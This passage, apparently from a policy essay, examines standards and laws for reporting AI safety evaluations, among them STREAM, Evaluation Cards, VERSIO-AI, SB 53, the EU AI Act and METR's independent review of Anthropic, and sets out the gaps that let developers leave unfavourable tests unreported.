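*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, each worth up to one point. A report must identify the model version, the safeguards that were active and the number of runs, and give suitable summary statistics, such as the average and maximum scores, with a measure of uncertainty. It must also state what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. For full credit on that criterion, it must state whether the company registered this interpretation in advance.

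None of the 28 criteria requires developers to list every test they ran. A developer could run five biological tests, report the two most reassuring and get full marks for both. The closest criterion requires developers to give results for major variations on a reported test, such as running it without safeguards, or state that they didn't try any. McCaslin and colleagues hope this will discourage cherry-picking, but it applies only to tests that appear in the report.

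*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that brings together about 102,000 already public results for 5,816 models. The tool flags missing settings, shows who reported each score and highlights disagreements between sources. Of the model–benchmark pairs it covers, 98.2% have results from only one party, so there is usually no score from anyone else to check them against. In 96.5% of entries, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result is missing.

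The tool can show that a model has no published score on a benchmark, but not whether the developer ran the test. Its fields are optional, and Reuel and colleagues leave pre-test commitments to preregistration systems. They argue that long forms have not caught on because they are too much work.

VERSIO-AI is Gringras and Salahshoor's 13-item checklist for academic papers. Its three core items are the exact model version, whether the paper's claim is about the frontier or a cheaper class of model, and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. Reporting these would take about two sentences, but authors often omit such details. In the audit, only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed the reasoning mode.

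Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the checklist can't directly assess what authors did not report. They also haven't settled which omissions should lead a journal to reject a paper without review. Their paper lists the three core items as the ones that count, while the separate specification lists the model version and the test date.

| Proposal | Would it reveal a test that was run but not reported? | Status |
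|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard recommendations | Yes, for tests on the leaderboard | Arena still allows private variants and withdrawals |
| STREAM | No, except for variations on a reported test | Voluntary standard, first version |
| Evaluation Cards | No | Working public tool |
| VERSIO-AI | No | Proposal, opened for comment in September 2026 |

No published study appears to show that any of these proposals has changed what developers report. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but they note that linking any improvement to the checklist would require a different kind of study.

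### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and include the results. But this applies only to assessments made under the company's own safety framework, so companies need not report tests done outside it. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban might cover a summary that leaves out an important bad result.

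SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far third parties were involved in their evaluations, but it does not require them to involve any or give outside evaluators a right of access. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence while giving government bodies the power to verify it. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

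The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and document the results for regulators, but not to publish the results. The Act gives the European Commission stronger access rights than California gives anyone. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also agree to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They publish summaries of their model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

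Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would go further by requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of those reports. In November 2026, the company's CEO outlined five principles for possible federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Three cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded inside companies. The other two would limit the speed of AI development.

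Such a law would make outside scrutiny compulsory, whereas SB 53 only requires companies to disclose how much they had. It remains a proposal, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Meanwhile, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic has begun giving METR "employee-like access".

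### The right to publish

Access does little for the public if the company controls what the evaluator can publish. METR's work at Anthropic shows what a limited right to publish can achieve. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

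METR was also able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Readers learned of the disagreement but couldn't examine all the evidence behind it.

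A stronger rule would guarantee publication of the evaluator's conclusions and let an independent body settle disputes over redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version.

Companies could still choose lenient evaluators, or commission several reviews and publish only the most favorable. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to prevent this. A regulator could also assign evaluators at random. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators report how they were selected, how they were paid, what conflicts of interest they have and how much access they had. These details would help readers spot a lenient evaluator but wouldn't reveal a review that a company had suppressed.

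### Secrecy, penalties and paperwork

Publishing every result in full would sometimes be dangerous, since a detailed report on a successful biological test could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give such details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which would add a statement to the public report. The public register could still list the test's general subject and mark its result as secret, so readers would at least know that the test took place.

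The same approach works less well for commercial secrets, because companies can apply that label to almost anything. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but such information includes evidence the public needs to judge how fast AI development is moving.

Full disclosure can also penalize the companies that test most. If each test has a 5% chance of producing an alarming result, a company that runs 10 tests has a 40% chance of getting at least one, while a company that runs 100 has a 99% chance. A journalist who counts alarming results will make the more careful company look worse. It would help to report the number of tests alongside the number of alarming results, and to compare companies only on a core set of tests that all of them must run. This is also a reason to make disclosure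 compulsory, since a company that voluntarily discloses everything will compete with others that disclose nothing.

Good reporting can also make an unsafe model look safe. STREAM scores only the quality of the reporting, so a model could do terribly on a biological safety test and its report could still earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and recommend a body with the power to withdraw auditors' accreditation. Regulators could reduce the risk by basing their decisions on the test results, and by treating a missing result as a reason to test the model, not as a pass.
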